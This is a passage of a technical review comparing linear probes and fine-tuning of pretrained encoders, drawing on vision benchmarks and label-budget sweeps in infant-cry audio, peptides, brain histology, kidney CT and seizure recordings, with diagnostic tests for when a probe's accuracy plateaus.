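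The table also shows which variations raise the floor. When colour and lighting already vary, varying the viewpoint as well lowers accuracy by 1.7 points for ordinary training, 12.4 for the AMDIM probe and 15.0 for the CMC probe. When colour already varies, adding texture lowers the AMDIM probe's accuracy by 14.5 points but raises the CMC probe's by 1.9. Newell and Deng suggest that AMDIM's local matching makes its features sensitive to small windows of the image, which random textures disrupt.

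Probe accuracy did not predict which encoder was best to fine-tune. Newell and Deng measured the benefit of pretraining by the labels it saves. If a fine-tuned network reaches some accuracy with $n$ labels and a network trained from scratch needs $\hat n$, the utility is

$$U(n) = \frac{\hat n}{n} - 1,$$

so matching 100 labels with 500 gives a utility of 4. AMDIM had the best probe on seven of the eight versions, but its utility was consistently below that of both CMC and rotation training. The probe on the rotation encoder never reached 40%, so its low score was a poor guide to how useful the weights were as a starting point.

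Utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels increased. It reached zero before accuracy levelled off, so the fine-tuned networks and the network trained from scratch ended up on the same accuracy curve. In this setting, pretraining reduced the number of labels needed but did not raise the final accuracy of a fine-tuned network.

Newell and Deng also froze part of the network and trained the rest. The network has three blocks of layers followed by two fully connected layers, so even with all three blocks frozen, the trainable part is somewhat more flexible than a linear probe. With 100 to 250 labels, some freezing helped. With more labels, accuracy fell as they froze more blocks, and full fine-tuning consistently reached the highest accuracy. The theory predicts this trade-off, since freezing leaves fewer weights to estimate but raises the lowest error the network can reach.

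### Where fine-tuning overtakes the probe

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found a similar crossover on real photographs. They transferred 13 ImageNet networks to 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Fine-tuning beat logistic regression on frozen features in 143 of the 156 combinations, generally by more on larger datasets. They chose the regularisation penalty for the logistic regression from 45 values, so a poorly chosen penalty is unlikely to explain the result.

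They then drew smaller training sets for one network, Inception v4. With 1 to 32 images per class, or 47 to 800 in total, the probe often matched or beat fine-tuning, but fine-tuning was better on larger sets. On FGVC Aircraft, a dataset of 100 aircraft variants, training from random weights caught up with fine-tuning at 16 images per class.

Pretraining also helped little with the full training sets for aircraft, cars and birds. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.09 to 1.15 compared with training from scratch. A factor of 1.15 raises an accuracy of 85% to about 87%. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's labels, which barely cover the distinctions these tasks require.

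As in the synthetic experiments, different networks did best under probing and under fine-tuning. A network's ImageNet accuracy explained 86% of the variation in average accuracy after fine-tuning but only 24% with frozen features.

The results conflict more when there are few labels. Zhai and colleagues found that fine-tuning was on average 8 points better than a linear probe with 1,000 labels. *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* compared the two methods on small subsets of a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, whose classes have between 5 and 500 images. With 200 labels, fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder was 3 to 8 points worse than a probe, depending on how the labels were chosen.

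Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different tasks. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, reran the 19 tasks of Zhai and colleagues with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Averaging their results within each of the benchmark's three groups gives:

| Group | Probe | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs (7 tasks) | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Satellite and medical images (4 tasks) | 80.6% | 80.3% |
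| Counting, distance, position and angle (8 tasks) | 38.1% | 55.9% |
| All 19 tasks | 57.0% | 63.6% |

Fine-tuning's overall lead comes from the last group, where it won all eight tasks. These tasks are far from ImageNet classification, and most use rendered scenes. The probe won five of the seven photograph tasks, including CIFAR-100, where it scored 48.5% against 33.2% for fine-tuning. The probe was also better on CIFAR-100 with few labels in the subset-selection study.

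Fine-tuning accuracy also depends on how widely its settings are searched. Evci and colleagues tried four settings for each task. Zhai and colleagues ran a much larger search on a similar network, including longer training and higher-resolution images. Their fine-tuning reached 48.9% on CIFAR-100, matching the probe, and 31.1% on the scene dataset SUN397, where Evci and colleagues got 16.6%. A probe's advantage with few labels may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to find good settings for fine-tuning.

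The fine-tuning recipe in the subset-selection study was fixed before any runs, and it may have stopped training too early. It used 30 passes over the data in batches of 32, which is only about 200 steps with 200 labels. The new classifier on top of the encoder also had a learning rate that started ten times lower than the probe's and decayed during training. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the fine-tuned classifier's weights could move only about a thirtieth as far as the probe's. With 400 labels and twice as many steps, the gap between fine-tuning and the probe disappeared. On class-balanced subsets, fine-tuning scored 54.3% and the probe 54.2%. Because the labels and the steps doubled together, it is unclear which closed the gap.

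### What the earlier layers still contain

Evci and colleagues argue that fine-tuning succeeds with few labels mainly by making better use of features the network already has. Suppose that a weight $w_{ij}$ connects a unit with activation $h_i$ to a unit with total input $z_j$, and that fine-tuning changes the weight by a small amount $\Delta w_{ij}$. To first order, the network's output $F$ becomes

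$$F(x; w+\Delta w) \approx F(x;w) + \sum_i h_i(x)\, c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta w_{ij}.$$

If each $c_i$ were the same for every input, the change would be a linear function of the activations in all layers, and a linear probe on those activations could imitate fine-tuning. In general $c_i$ depends on the input, so this argument motivates such a probe but doesn't prove that it can imitate fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues used gradient features, which keep this dependence, and a linear model on them came within about 3 points of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

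Head2Toe is a linear probe built on this idea. It pools the activations of each layer to a manageable size, scales each layer's features to the same overall length and joins them, which can give over a million features. It then fits a linear classifier with the group-lasso penalty

$$\sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{c} w_{ic}^2},$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $c$. The penalty pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero together, so $s_i$ measures how much the classifier relies on that feature. Head2Toe keeps the features with the largest $s_i$, often a few thousand, and fits a new classifier to them without a penalty. Cross-validation on the training labels decides how many to keep.

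With the ResNet-50 and 1,000 labels per task, selected results were:

| Task | Last layer | All layers, L2 penalty | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 47.5% | 81.1% | 84.1% | 87.8% | 59.3% |
| Position of a shape (dSprites) | 40.4% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| Camera elevation (SmallNORB) | 25.5% | 40.0% | 43.1% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
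| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 47.1% | 33.2% | 11.0% |
| Mean of all 19 tasks | 57.0% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 42.1% |

The digit results fit the argument well, since reading all the layers closes 37 of the 40 points between the last-layer probe and fine-tuning. Most of what fine-tuning gained was therefore already available in the frozen network. The position task fits badly, because Head2Toe remains 30 points behind fine-tuning and 23 behind even a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning probably learned something new there, although Head2Toe's pooling may also have made the shape's location less precise.

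Giving the probe features from more layers did not help on CIFAR-100. The photographs resemble ImageNet's, so the last layer already has suitable features, and the extra layers mostly add weights to estimate. Dubois and colleagues' results with the MUGS encoder showed the same drawback of having more weights to estimate, and it was much larger with three labels per class.

On average, Head2Toe beat fine-tuning by 2 points with the ResNet-50 and tied with it with a vision transformer, at 63.3% against 63.2%. Training it took under 1% of the computation that fine-tuning needed. However, Evci and colleagues searched 24 settings for Head2Toe and only four for fine-tuning, and the larger search by Zhai and colleagues raised fine-tuning's average to 71.2%. Head2Toe therefore matches lightly tuned fine-tuning, but carefully tuned fine-tuning may still be better when there is enough computation for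 it.

A control experiment also suggests that earlier layers contributed less to the gain than it first appears. When Evci and colleagues added one intermediate layer to the last-layer features, choosing the layer with the best test accuracy, the average improvement was 3.5%. When they added the last-layer features of a second ResNet-50 with a different random seed, the result was only 1% lower. Much of the average gain seems to come from having a larger and more varied set of features.

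Adding a layer helped more on tasks further from ImageNet. The rank correlation between the gain and a measure of closeness to ImageNet was −0.75. This measure is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of training from scratch. The gain is also measured from the probe's accuracy, so a low probe score both makes a task look more distant and leaves more room to improve. This alone would produce some of the correlation.

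Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found support for the same pattern in larger encoders. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, they probed vision transformers at many depths, and probes on later layers did worse mainly when the task's data differed from the pretraining data.

A larger study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, looked inside the layers as well. Each transformer layer contains an attention step, which mixes information between patches, and a feedforward step, which processes each patch separately. The standard probe reads the output of the final layer. The study tested eight points within each layer, using 15 vision encoders and 18 datasets, and averaged the features over all patches. For the 307-million-parameter model in each family, the results were:

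| Encoder family | Standard probe | Gain from the last feedforward activation | Gain from the best location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT (supervised) | 66.0% | +2.3 | +4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | +0.7 | +1.8 |

The gains are in points. The feedforward activation, the hidden layer inside the feedforward step, beat the standard output in 64% of the 270 encoder-dataset pairs. The last column shows the gain from using the location with the best test accuracy for each dataset, so it is an upper limit on what a user could gain. In language models, a fixed location about 60% of the way through the network recovered 86% of the gain from choosing the best one.

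The gains were largest on hard tasks. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple sketches, the best location added 8.4 points to DINOv2's 59.6%. It added only 0.1 points on a set of flower photographs, where the standard probe scored 99.6%. Across the 18 datasets, the rank correlation between the gain and the standard probe's error was 0.87, which is high partly because a probe with little error has little room to improve.

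The hidden layer usually has more features than the layer's output, so its advantage may come partly from having more features. In theory, a probe on more features also needs more labels to keep estimation error low, so a gain measured with a large training set could shrink or reverse with a few labels per class.

Changing the probe's location in the network did not give high accuracy on every task. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, the standard DINOv3 probe scored 5.1%. The best location nearly doubled this to 10.0%, but the probe still misclassified 90% of the images.

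### Masked-reconstruction encoders and attention-based probes

Encoders trained by masked reconstruction tend to do poorly under linear probing but well after fine-tuning. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) attributes the poor probing results to how information is distributed across the encoder's output vectors. A vision transformer produces one feature vector per image patch and often an extra summary vector. Contrastive and self-distillation methods train a vector for the whole image, so the summary is usually good. Masked reconstruction works on individual patches, which leaves useful information spread over the patch vectors, and a probe that reads only the summary misses much of it.

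Averaging the patch vectors is a common alternative, but it dilutes small details. If an object covers 10 of an image's 196 patches, the patches that show it contribute only 5% of the average. An attention-based probe learns which patches to weight more heavily. In the version that *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) uses, a small network $g$ gives each patch vector $z_p$ a score, and the probe classifies the weighted average

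$$z = \sum_p a_p z_p, \qquad a_p = \frac{\exp g(z_p)}{\sum_q \exp g(z_q)}.$$

The encoder stays frozen and the final classifier is still linear, but the probe as a whole is nonlinear because the weights $a_p$ depend on the image.

Training several probes on one encoder can show what limited the simplest probe's accuracy. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses four: a linear probe on the average of the patch features, a linear probe on the summary vector, an attention-based probe, and an attention-based probe with a small nonlinear network before the classifier. If attention alone raises accuracy a lot, the averaging or the summary vector was the limit. If accuracy rises only when the nonlinear network is added, the features contained the information but a linear classifier could not use it.

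Bär and colleagues show how such a comparison changes with the number of labels, although their encoder learned from labelled images rather than by masked reconstruction. Their linear probe uses the output of an attention-pooling layer learned during pretraining. Their attention-based probe replaces that layer with a new one trained on the patch vectors. The last row of each group in the table gives results with random changes added to the frozen features during training.

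| Data and method | 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots | 25 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven datasets, linear probe | 49.1% | 62.7% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Seven datasets, attention-based | 51.0% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| Seven datasets, attention-based with altered features | 55.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, linear probe | 11.8% | 15.0% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| SVHN, attention-based | 20.7% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 47.4% |
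| SVHN, attention-based with altered features | 21.8% | 31.0% | 43.5% | 50.3% |

On SVHN, the attention-based probe more than doubled the linear probe's accuracy at 25 shots. The patch vectors still contained information about the digits, but the pretrained pooling layer had apparently made it hard to read. The average gap between the two probes grows with more shots because of SVHN. Without that dataset, the attention-based probe leads by about 2 points at 5, 10 and 25 shots.

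With very few labels, training a new pooling layer can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet with one label per class, an attention-based probe without weight decay scored 57.9%, nearly 9 points below the linear probe, because it had to learn both how to combine patches and how to classify images from 1,000 labeled images.

### Altering the frozen features during training

Networks that train on images usually see randomly altered copies, such as crops or brighter versions. Bär and colleagues tested 18 such alterations on saved features instead, which avoids running the encoder again. They rescale the features to the range from 0 to 1, apply an ordinary image operation, and scale them back. Their most reliable alteration copies a change in brightness. Write $f_{p,c}$ for feature $c$ of patch $p$, and let $r_c$ be the range of that feature, its maximum minus its minimum. Ignoring any clipping, the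 altered feature is

$$\tilde f_{p,c} = f_{p,c} + \delta_c\, r_c,$$

where $\delta_c$ is a random number drawn separately for each feature. All patches in an image receive the same shift, so the differences between patches survive.

On ImageNet this raised the accuracy of the attention-based probe by 6.1 points at one shot, 1.6 at 5, 0.9 at 10 and 0.3 at 25. The gain shrinks as labels increase, which suggests that the alterations reduce estimation error but barely change the error floor, since they cannot restore information the encoder discarded. Operations that move patches around, such as rotation and translation, consistently reduced accuracy.

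For a plain linear probe, a simpler method can have the same effect. Add independent noise with mean zero and variance $v_c$ to each feature $z_c$. With squared loss, the expected loss on one example becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - w^\top(z+\epsilon)\big)^2\Big] = (y-w^\top z)^2 + \sum_c v_c w_c^2,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a ridge penalty on the weights. A well-tuned penalty therefore already does what this kind of noise would do. Attention-based probes are not linear, so altered features may help them in ways that a penalty on the weights cannot.

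### Four tests for a probe that has stopped improving

These experiments support a sequence of tests, starting with those that need the fewest resources. All the tests should use the same labelled examples and test set. With 10,000 test images and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so differences smaller than one point may be noise unless one compares the methods image by image.

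1. Refit the penalty over a wide range, using the largest label budget available. If accuracy rises, at least part of the plateau came from fitting the probe badly. If the best penalty is at the end of the range, the range was too narrow. If nothing changes and there are many times more labels than features, the linear probe is probably close to its floor. With fewer labels than features, the curve may still be rising slowly, and collecting more labels remains worthwhile.

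2. Train a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, on the same features. Higher test accuracy means that the features contain information a linear classifier can't use, so changing the classifier is enough to lower the error. Lower test accuracy is harder to interpret. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) estimated distances in a scene from the last layer of a vision transformer, with an average error of 0.99 metres for a linear probe and 1.26 metres for a small neural network. The network had about 197,000 weights against 769 and could have represented the linear solution, so it must have been badly fitted or overfitted. *From Edges to Depth* concludes that the distance signal is linear, but an overfitted network can't rule out a nonlinear one. A large gap between training and test accuracy would show that the nonlinear probe needs more regularisation or more labels before its result means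 anything. If it is well fitted and still no better, the features themselves probably lack the information.

3. Add features from earlier layers, or let an attention-based probe read the patch vectors. A gain means that the encoder still has the information somewhere but its final output loses it or makes it hard to use, as with the digits in SVHN. The choice of layer should use validation data, because picking the best of many layers on the test set inflates the gain. Adding the same number of features from a second encoder, as Evci and colleagues did, checks whether the extra width alone would have helped. If accuracy is still far too low at the best layer, as on RxRx1, another linear probe on this encoder is unlikely to fix it.

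4. Unfreeze the encoder, perhaps starting with its last block, and tune the learning rate and the number of steps. If fine-tuning reaches a clearly higher accuracy, the input contains enough information and the frozen weights were the limit. Training from scratch then shows how much the pretrained weights contribute; in Newell and Deng's experiments they made no difference once there were enough labels. If fine-tuning levels off at the same accuracy as the probe, the cause may be wrong test labels or inputs that do not determine the class, although an architecture that cannot do the task would look the same. If fine-tuning does worse, there may be too few labels or the recipe may be poor, and the result says little about the probe's floor.

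Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) unfreezes an encoder while training fewer weights than full fine-tuning. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a learned correction $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. If LoRA beats the probe, a low-rank change to the encoder was enough to lower the error floor. If it does not, full fine-tuning still might, because the task may need a weight change that a low-rank correction cannot express.

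## Evidence from medicine, biology, audio and language models

In medicine, biology and audio, labeling often requires experts, so researchers have to choose between a probe and fine-tuning with only a few hundred labels. In recent experiments in these fields that vary the number of labels, the point where fine-tuning overtakes the probe differs widely. Some of the plateaus and gaps they report also have causes other than the encoder.

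### The budget at which fine-tuning catches up

*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026) used wav2vec 2.0, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled speech, to tell babies' hunger cries from cries of pain or discomfort. The corpus has 541 training and 120 test recordings. Performance is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are right. Always choosing the more common class gives a macro-F1 of 0.388. Wu averaged the probes' scores over 20 random draws of the labels, and the fine-tuning scores over ten draws with three training runs each.

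| Method | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class | All 541 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.511 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Probe after further pretraining on cries | 0.467 | 0.576 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.493 | 0.688 | 0.792 |

Fine-tuning trails the plain probe by 0.175 at ten labels per class and leads it by 0.056 with all the labels. Interpolating linearly between these gaps on a logarithmic label axis gives a crossover at around 150 labels in total. At 50 labels per class, the plain probe was still slightly ahead of fine-tuning. Wu tested for a crossover at that budget using the probe with further pretraining instead. Fine-tuning led that probe by 0.022 over the ten shared draws, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.053. Treating each training run as a separate observation would narrow the interval to between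 0.003 and 0.041, but runs on the same draw share their labels, so Wu rightly relies on the wider one.

Fine-tuning's lead with all the labels is also uncertain. An accuracy difference of the same 0.056 would be about seven of the 120 test recordings, and the three training runs don't measure the uncertainty from testing on so few recordings. Wu also reports a higher score, 0.822, for the same setting in a smaller version of the sweep.

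The fine-tuning in the table was Wu's second attempt. The first updated every weight with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and its three runs with all the labels scored 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38. Wu then stabilised training by lowering the learning rate tenfold and freezing the layers that process the raw waveform. The probe's 0.736 lies between the first attempt's average of 0.453 and the second's 0.792.

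Gawade, Izdebski and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze, Diffuse, Decode*, found an earlier crossover in a search for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that stop bacteria from growing. For each of six bacterial species, a classifier predicted which peptides work at a low concentration. They trained on 20, 50 or 100 labels, half of them active peptides, and repeated each setting ten times. They scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random active peptide above a random inactive one. Fine-tuning was the worst method in every species with few labels but had caught up by 100 labels. With each species' full training set, between 234 and 3,699 peptides, its AUC exceeded the probe's by an average of 0.015 with one encoder and 0.044 with another.

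The largest gap at 20 labels, about 0.14, is for *Enterococcus faecium*, the species with the least data. Its test set has only 59 peptides, so an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06. Fine-tuning also varied so much between draws that several gaps at 20 labels were not statistically significant. Gawade and colleagues also gave the probe more flexibility, tuning its penalty over eight orders of magnitude but using only one learning rate for fine-tuning.

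The two tasks in *CytoNet* (Schiffer, Boztoprak and colleagues, 2025) gave opposite results. Schiffer and colleagues pretrained an encoder on microscope images of the human cerebral cortex so that patches from nearby places in the brain had similar features. One task is to mark the six layers of the cortex in an image patch. The labelled patches all come from one brain, which was also in the pretraining data. Schiffer and colleagues therefore pretrained a twin encoder with a different brain in place of that one. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over five runs.

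| Encoder and method | 7 patches | 36 patches | 73 patches | 146 patches | 732 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CytoNet, probe | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| CytoNet, fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Twin, probe | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Twin, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Probe scores rise smoothly as patches are added, but the scores of fine-tuned encoders are erratic. With all 732 patches, four of CytoNet's five fine-tuning runs scored below 0.10 and the fifth scored 0.81, for a misleading average of 0.21. Too few labels can't be the cause, because the same encoder averaged 0.78 with a fifth of the patches. Schiffer and colleagues attribute the erratic scores to the instability of fine-tuning a large network on a small dataset. Yet fine-tuning the twin, which has the same architecture and amount of pretraining data,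 beat probing it at every budget from 7 to 146 patches. Each patch has labels at 1,024 positions, so even seven patches provide about 7,000 labels, though neighbouring positions are usually alike.

The other task is to recognise 95 areas of the cortex in images from a different laboratory. Fine-tuning performed better at every budget, with three runs at each.

| Method | 3 per area | 15 per area | 30 per area | 59 per area | 149 per area | 297 per area |
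| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CytoNet, probe | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CytoNet, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Fine-tuning with 15 patches per area matched the probe with 297 per area. Fine-tuning may have worked with few labels per class because even the smallest training set had 285 labels in total, more than the estimated crossover for infant cries, or because Schiffer and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each method. The images all come from one donor, and neighbouring tissue sections were divided between training and testing, so the scores apply to new sections of the same brain.

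The crossover, the number of labels above which fine-tuning beats a linear probe, varies too much across these sweeps to support a general rule such as "fine-tune above 100 labels". It is about 100 labels for the peptides, about 150 for the cries, and below the smallest budget tested for brain areas. For cortical layers, it depends on which of two nearly identical encoders is fine-tuned. A sweep on one task measures the crossover for one encoder and one fine-tuning recipe, and a better recipe could lower it.

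### Which of these plateaus are error floors

Wu concludes that probes on frozen features stop improving after a modest number of labels, but the averaged scores show only a slowdown. The plain probe's score rises by about 0.017 each time the labels double between 10 and 50 per class, and by about 0.012 per doubling from there to the full training set. In Wu's smaller sweep, with three runs at each label count, the probe scored 0.679 at 10 labels per class and 0.676 at 50. That apparent plateau was probably due to chance, because over 20 draws the score rose by 0.039 between the same two points. The full training set has 541 labels, fewer than the encoder's 768 features, so the probe may still have useful directions to learn.

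Another of Wu's experiments shows that a probe can score low even when the encoder's features support a higher score. The task was to distinguish pain cries from all other cries in a second corpus. A probe trained on 315 recordings from that corpus scored 0.571, while a probe trained on the larger corpus from the sweep scored 0.786 on the same test recordings. Both probes were linear classifiers on the same features, so the first was probably limited by its training data.

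Wu found near-copies of recordings shared between the two corpora, but removing them widened the gap to 0.442 versus 0.803. But the second corpus has only 78 test recordings, and none of Wu's comparisons of this kind reached statistical significance on its own. Unreliable labels are one possible cause of the low score. Caregivers infer the reason for a cry from the context, and across the raw versions of Wu's corpora, 349 groups of identical recordings had conflicting labels. Some of these conflicts may come from repackaging and renaming, so the count doesn't measure how often caregivers disagree.

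For the 95 brain areas, the evidence for a true floor is much stronger. The largest training set has 28,215 patches for 768 features, and the probe gained only 0.01 from the last doubling of labels. Fine-tuning scored 0.19 higher on the same test images, which rules out wrong test labels as the cause of the probe's plateau. Schiffer and colleagues sampled patches with replacement, so the largest training set contains repeats, especially in areas with few patches, and these flatten the end of the curve a little. Fine-tuning used the same sets and gained 0.02 over the last doubling, so repeats can explain only a small part of the gap.

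Other frozen encoders levelled off at different scores on these images. Virchow2, trained on pathology slides, reached 0.49. DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, rose only from 0.17 at 15 patches per area to 0.20 at 297, and a network trained from scratch overtook it at 30 patches. CytoNet's scores may differ partly because it processes a whole patch, about 4 millimetres across, while the other encoders processed 16 separate tiles, whose features Schiffer and colleagues averaged. Averaging loses the order of the tiles, and brain areas differ partly in how their layers are arranged from the surface inwards. These ceilings therefore depend on both the encoder and how its features are pooled, and another way of pooling might raise them.

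The peptide study contains a test of whether the missing accuracy was in the frozen features all along. The method that Gawade and colleagues propose keeps the encoder frozen but replaces the linear readout with a nonlinear one. It has four steps:

1. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the labels from the frozen features.
2. Treat two peptides as similar when many trees sort them into the same final group.
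3. Train a small network to summarise each peptide's similarities to the training peptides in 32 numbers.
4. Train a linear classifier on those 32 numbers.

| Average AUC, all labels | Hyformer | ESM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.836 | 0.812 |
| Nonlinear readout of the frozen features | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| Probe on features compressed without labels | 0.774 | 0.781 |

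The nonlinear readout recovers about three quarters of fine-tuning's advantage with either encoder, so the frozen features already contained most of the information the linear probe missed, but in a form it could not use. The gains are small, and with Hyformer on *Escherichia coli* the linear probe did better, at 0.882 against 0.864. Between 20 and 100 labels, the nonlinear readout was no better than the probe in five of the six species, as expected if a more flexible classifier needs more labels to outperform a simpler one.

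The last row of the table shows that compressing the same features with an autoencoder, without using the labels, lowered accuracy in nearly every case. Like PCA, an autoencoder can discard information that the task depends on.

### Gaps that come from unmatched inputs

Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, report one of the widest gaps between a probe and fine-tuning. The task is to decide from a CT scan whether each kidney is abnormal, and the training set has 2,167 scans from 632 patients. The encoder, SuPreM, was trained to outline organs in about 9,200 abdominal scans. They froze it, averaged the features at each of five depths and fitted a logistic regression to each average. The probe at the best depth reached an AUC of 0.605, while the fine-tuned model reached 0.840. They conclude that a linear classifier cannot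 recover a significant part of the encoder's useful signal.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage that has nothing to do with fine-tuning. Alongside the scan, it received a map marking the kidneys and the suspected cysts and tumours, produced by a separate segmentation network. Averaged over the two kidneys, the fine-tuned results for each input were:

| Input to the fine-tuned model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
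| Whole scan | 0.63 |
| Scan cropped to the kidneys | 0.71 |
| Cropped scan with outlines of the kidneys | 0.84 |
| Cropped scan with outlines of kidneys, cysts and tumours | 0.84 |

Liang and colleagues do not state which input the probe received. If it received the whole scan, fine-tuning added only about 0.02. If it received the cropped scan, fine-tuning added about 0.11, and the outlines account for more than half of the reported gap. The full gap of 0.235 is due to fine-tuning only if the probe also had the outlines.

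Averaging the features may also limit this probe's accuracy. The median lesion is 1.2 centimetres across, less than one cubic centimetre of tissue, so it contributes very little to an average over both kidneys and their surroundings. The fine-tuned network also averages its features before classifying, but it can learn to make a lesion's signal strong enough to detect after averaging. An attention-based probe on the same frozen features would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

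Liang and colleagues varied the amount of training data only for a fine-tuned detection model, whose AUC rose from about 0.55 with 5% of the examinations to about 0.80 with all of them. They did not do this for the probe, so its score of 0.605 could stay about the same with more training data or rise well above that.

### Probes that read the wrong layer or stop too early

Sometimes the probe itself is at fault. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* reanalyses a method that Dani and Liebe proposed earlier in 2026 for detecting seizures in brain recordings. The method continues the self-supervised training of a pretrained encoder on unlabelled recordings from the new dataset, updating only the last block, and then fits a linear probe. Dani and Liebe reported that this raised the AUC (on a scale from 0 to 100) from 46.9 to 83.1 for the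 BIOT encoder and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod.

The released code loads the pretrained weights for the adaptation step only if the user sets an option that none of the supplied configuration files sets. The adapted probe therefore started from random weights, while the ordinary probe used the pretrained encoder. When the reanalysis started both from the pretrained weights, BIOT's gain fell from 38.1 points to 0.5.

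With CBraMod, the probe also used the wrong output. It was given the output of the final pretraining layer, which reconstructs a piece of the signal from the encoder's features, instead of the features themselves. The frozen encoder also ran with dropout on, which randomly deletes part of the computation each time. Using the features with dropout off raised the ordinary probe's score from 65.4 to 92.0, a gain almost as large as the one originally claimed for adaptation. Adaptation then added 0.01 points.

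How long a probe trains can matter too, because an undertrained probe can favour one set of features over another that contains exactly the same information. Take uncorrelated features, a loss of half the squared error, and gradient descent from zero weights with step size $\eta$. Along a feature with variance $\mu$, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the best weight by $1-\eta\mu$. After $T$ steps the probe has learned a share

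$$1-(1-\eta\mu)^T$$

of that weight. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the share is 63%. If adaptation did nothing except triple the size of the feature, $\mu$ would be 0.09 and the share would exceed 99.9%. The probe on the adapted features would look better, although a fully trained probe would do equally well on both. AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradient, but its limited step size can still put small features that need large weights at a disadvantage.

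The reanalysis tested for this by giving every probe the same search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 passes through the data instead of ten. It covered two seizure datasets and several ways of dividing up the patients. The short recipe had shown gains of 1.9 to 9.2 points for BIOT across rotating groups of test patients, and equal tuning shrank them. Over 18 comparisons with tuned probes, the average effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points. Twelve were equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and the other six were inconclusive. The huge gains disappeared with tuning, but adaptation may still add a few points in some comparisons.

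A test set can also have many examples but too few patients to compare encoders reliably. The original split has 16,964 ten-second test windows from only two patients. On those two, probes on BIOT's pretrained features scored 41.2 and 64.0, while probes on features from a random, untrained network scored 97.0 and 86.1. Over five different groups of test patients, with corrected labels, the difference between pretrained and random features was only 0.2 points.

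The labels needed correcting because the usual rule for this dataset counts a window as a seizure only if a seizure starts or ends inside it, so windows in the middle of a long seizure count as normal. Under that rule, 70 of the 114 regular test windows that contain seizure activity have the wrong label for a seizure detector. At least 14 papers have used the same protocol, and a plateau in any of them could come from the test labels or the two patients.

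Wu's infant-cry study had a similar error that was harder to notice. The code listed four penalty strengths to try but never passed them to the classifier, so every probe used the default. After an outside check found the error, Wu corrected the code and reran everything, and the search then selected values across the whole range, from 0.01 to 10. Checking that the fitted weights change with the penalty can catch this kind of error.

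### Whether unlabelled data from the task raises the ceiling

The seizure results do not settle whether further pretraining on unlabelled data works in general. For infant cries, it made the probe slightly worse. Wu continued wav2vec 2.0's pretraining on 4,537 unlabelled cries, and the probe's score fell at every number of labels tested, from 0.736 to 0.705 with all the labels. The run was short, at 283 training steps, and Wu left open what a longer one would do. In an earlier run, the unlabelled cries included the test recordings, and the probe scored 0.761, so pretraining on the test inputs, even without their labels, turned a small loss into a small gain.

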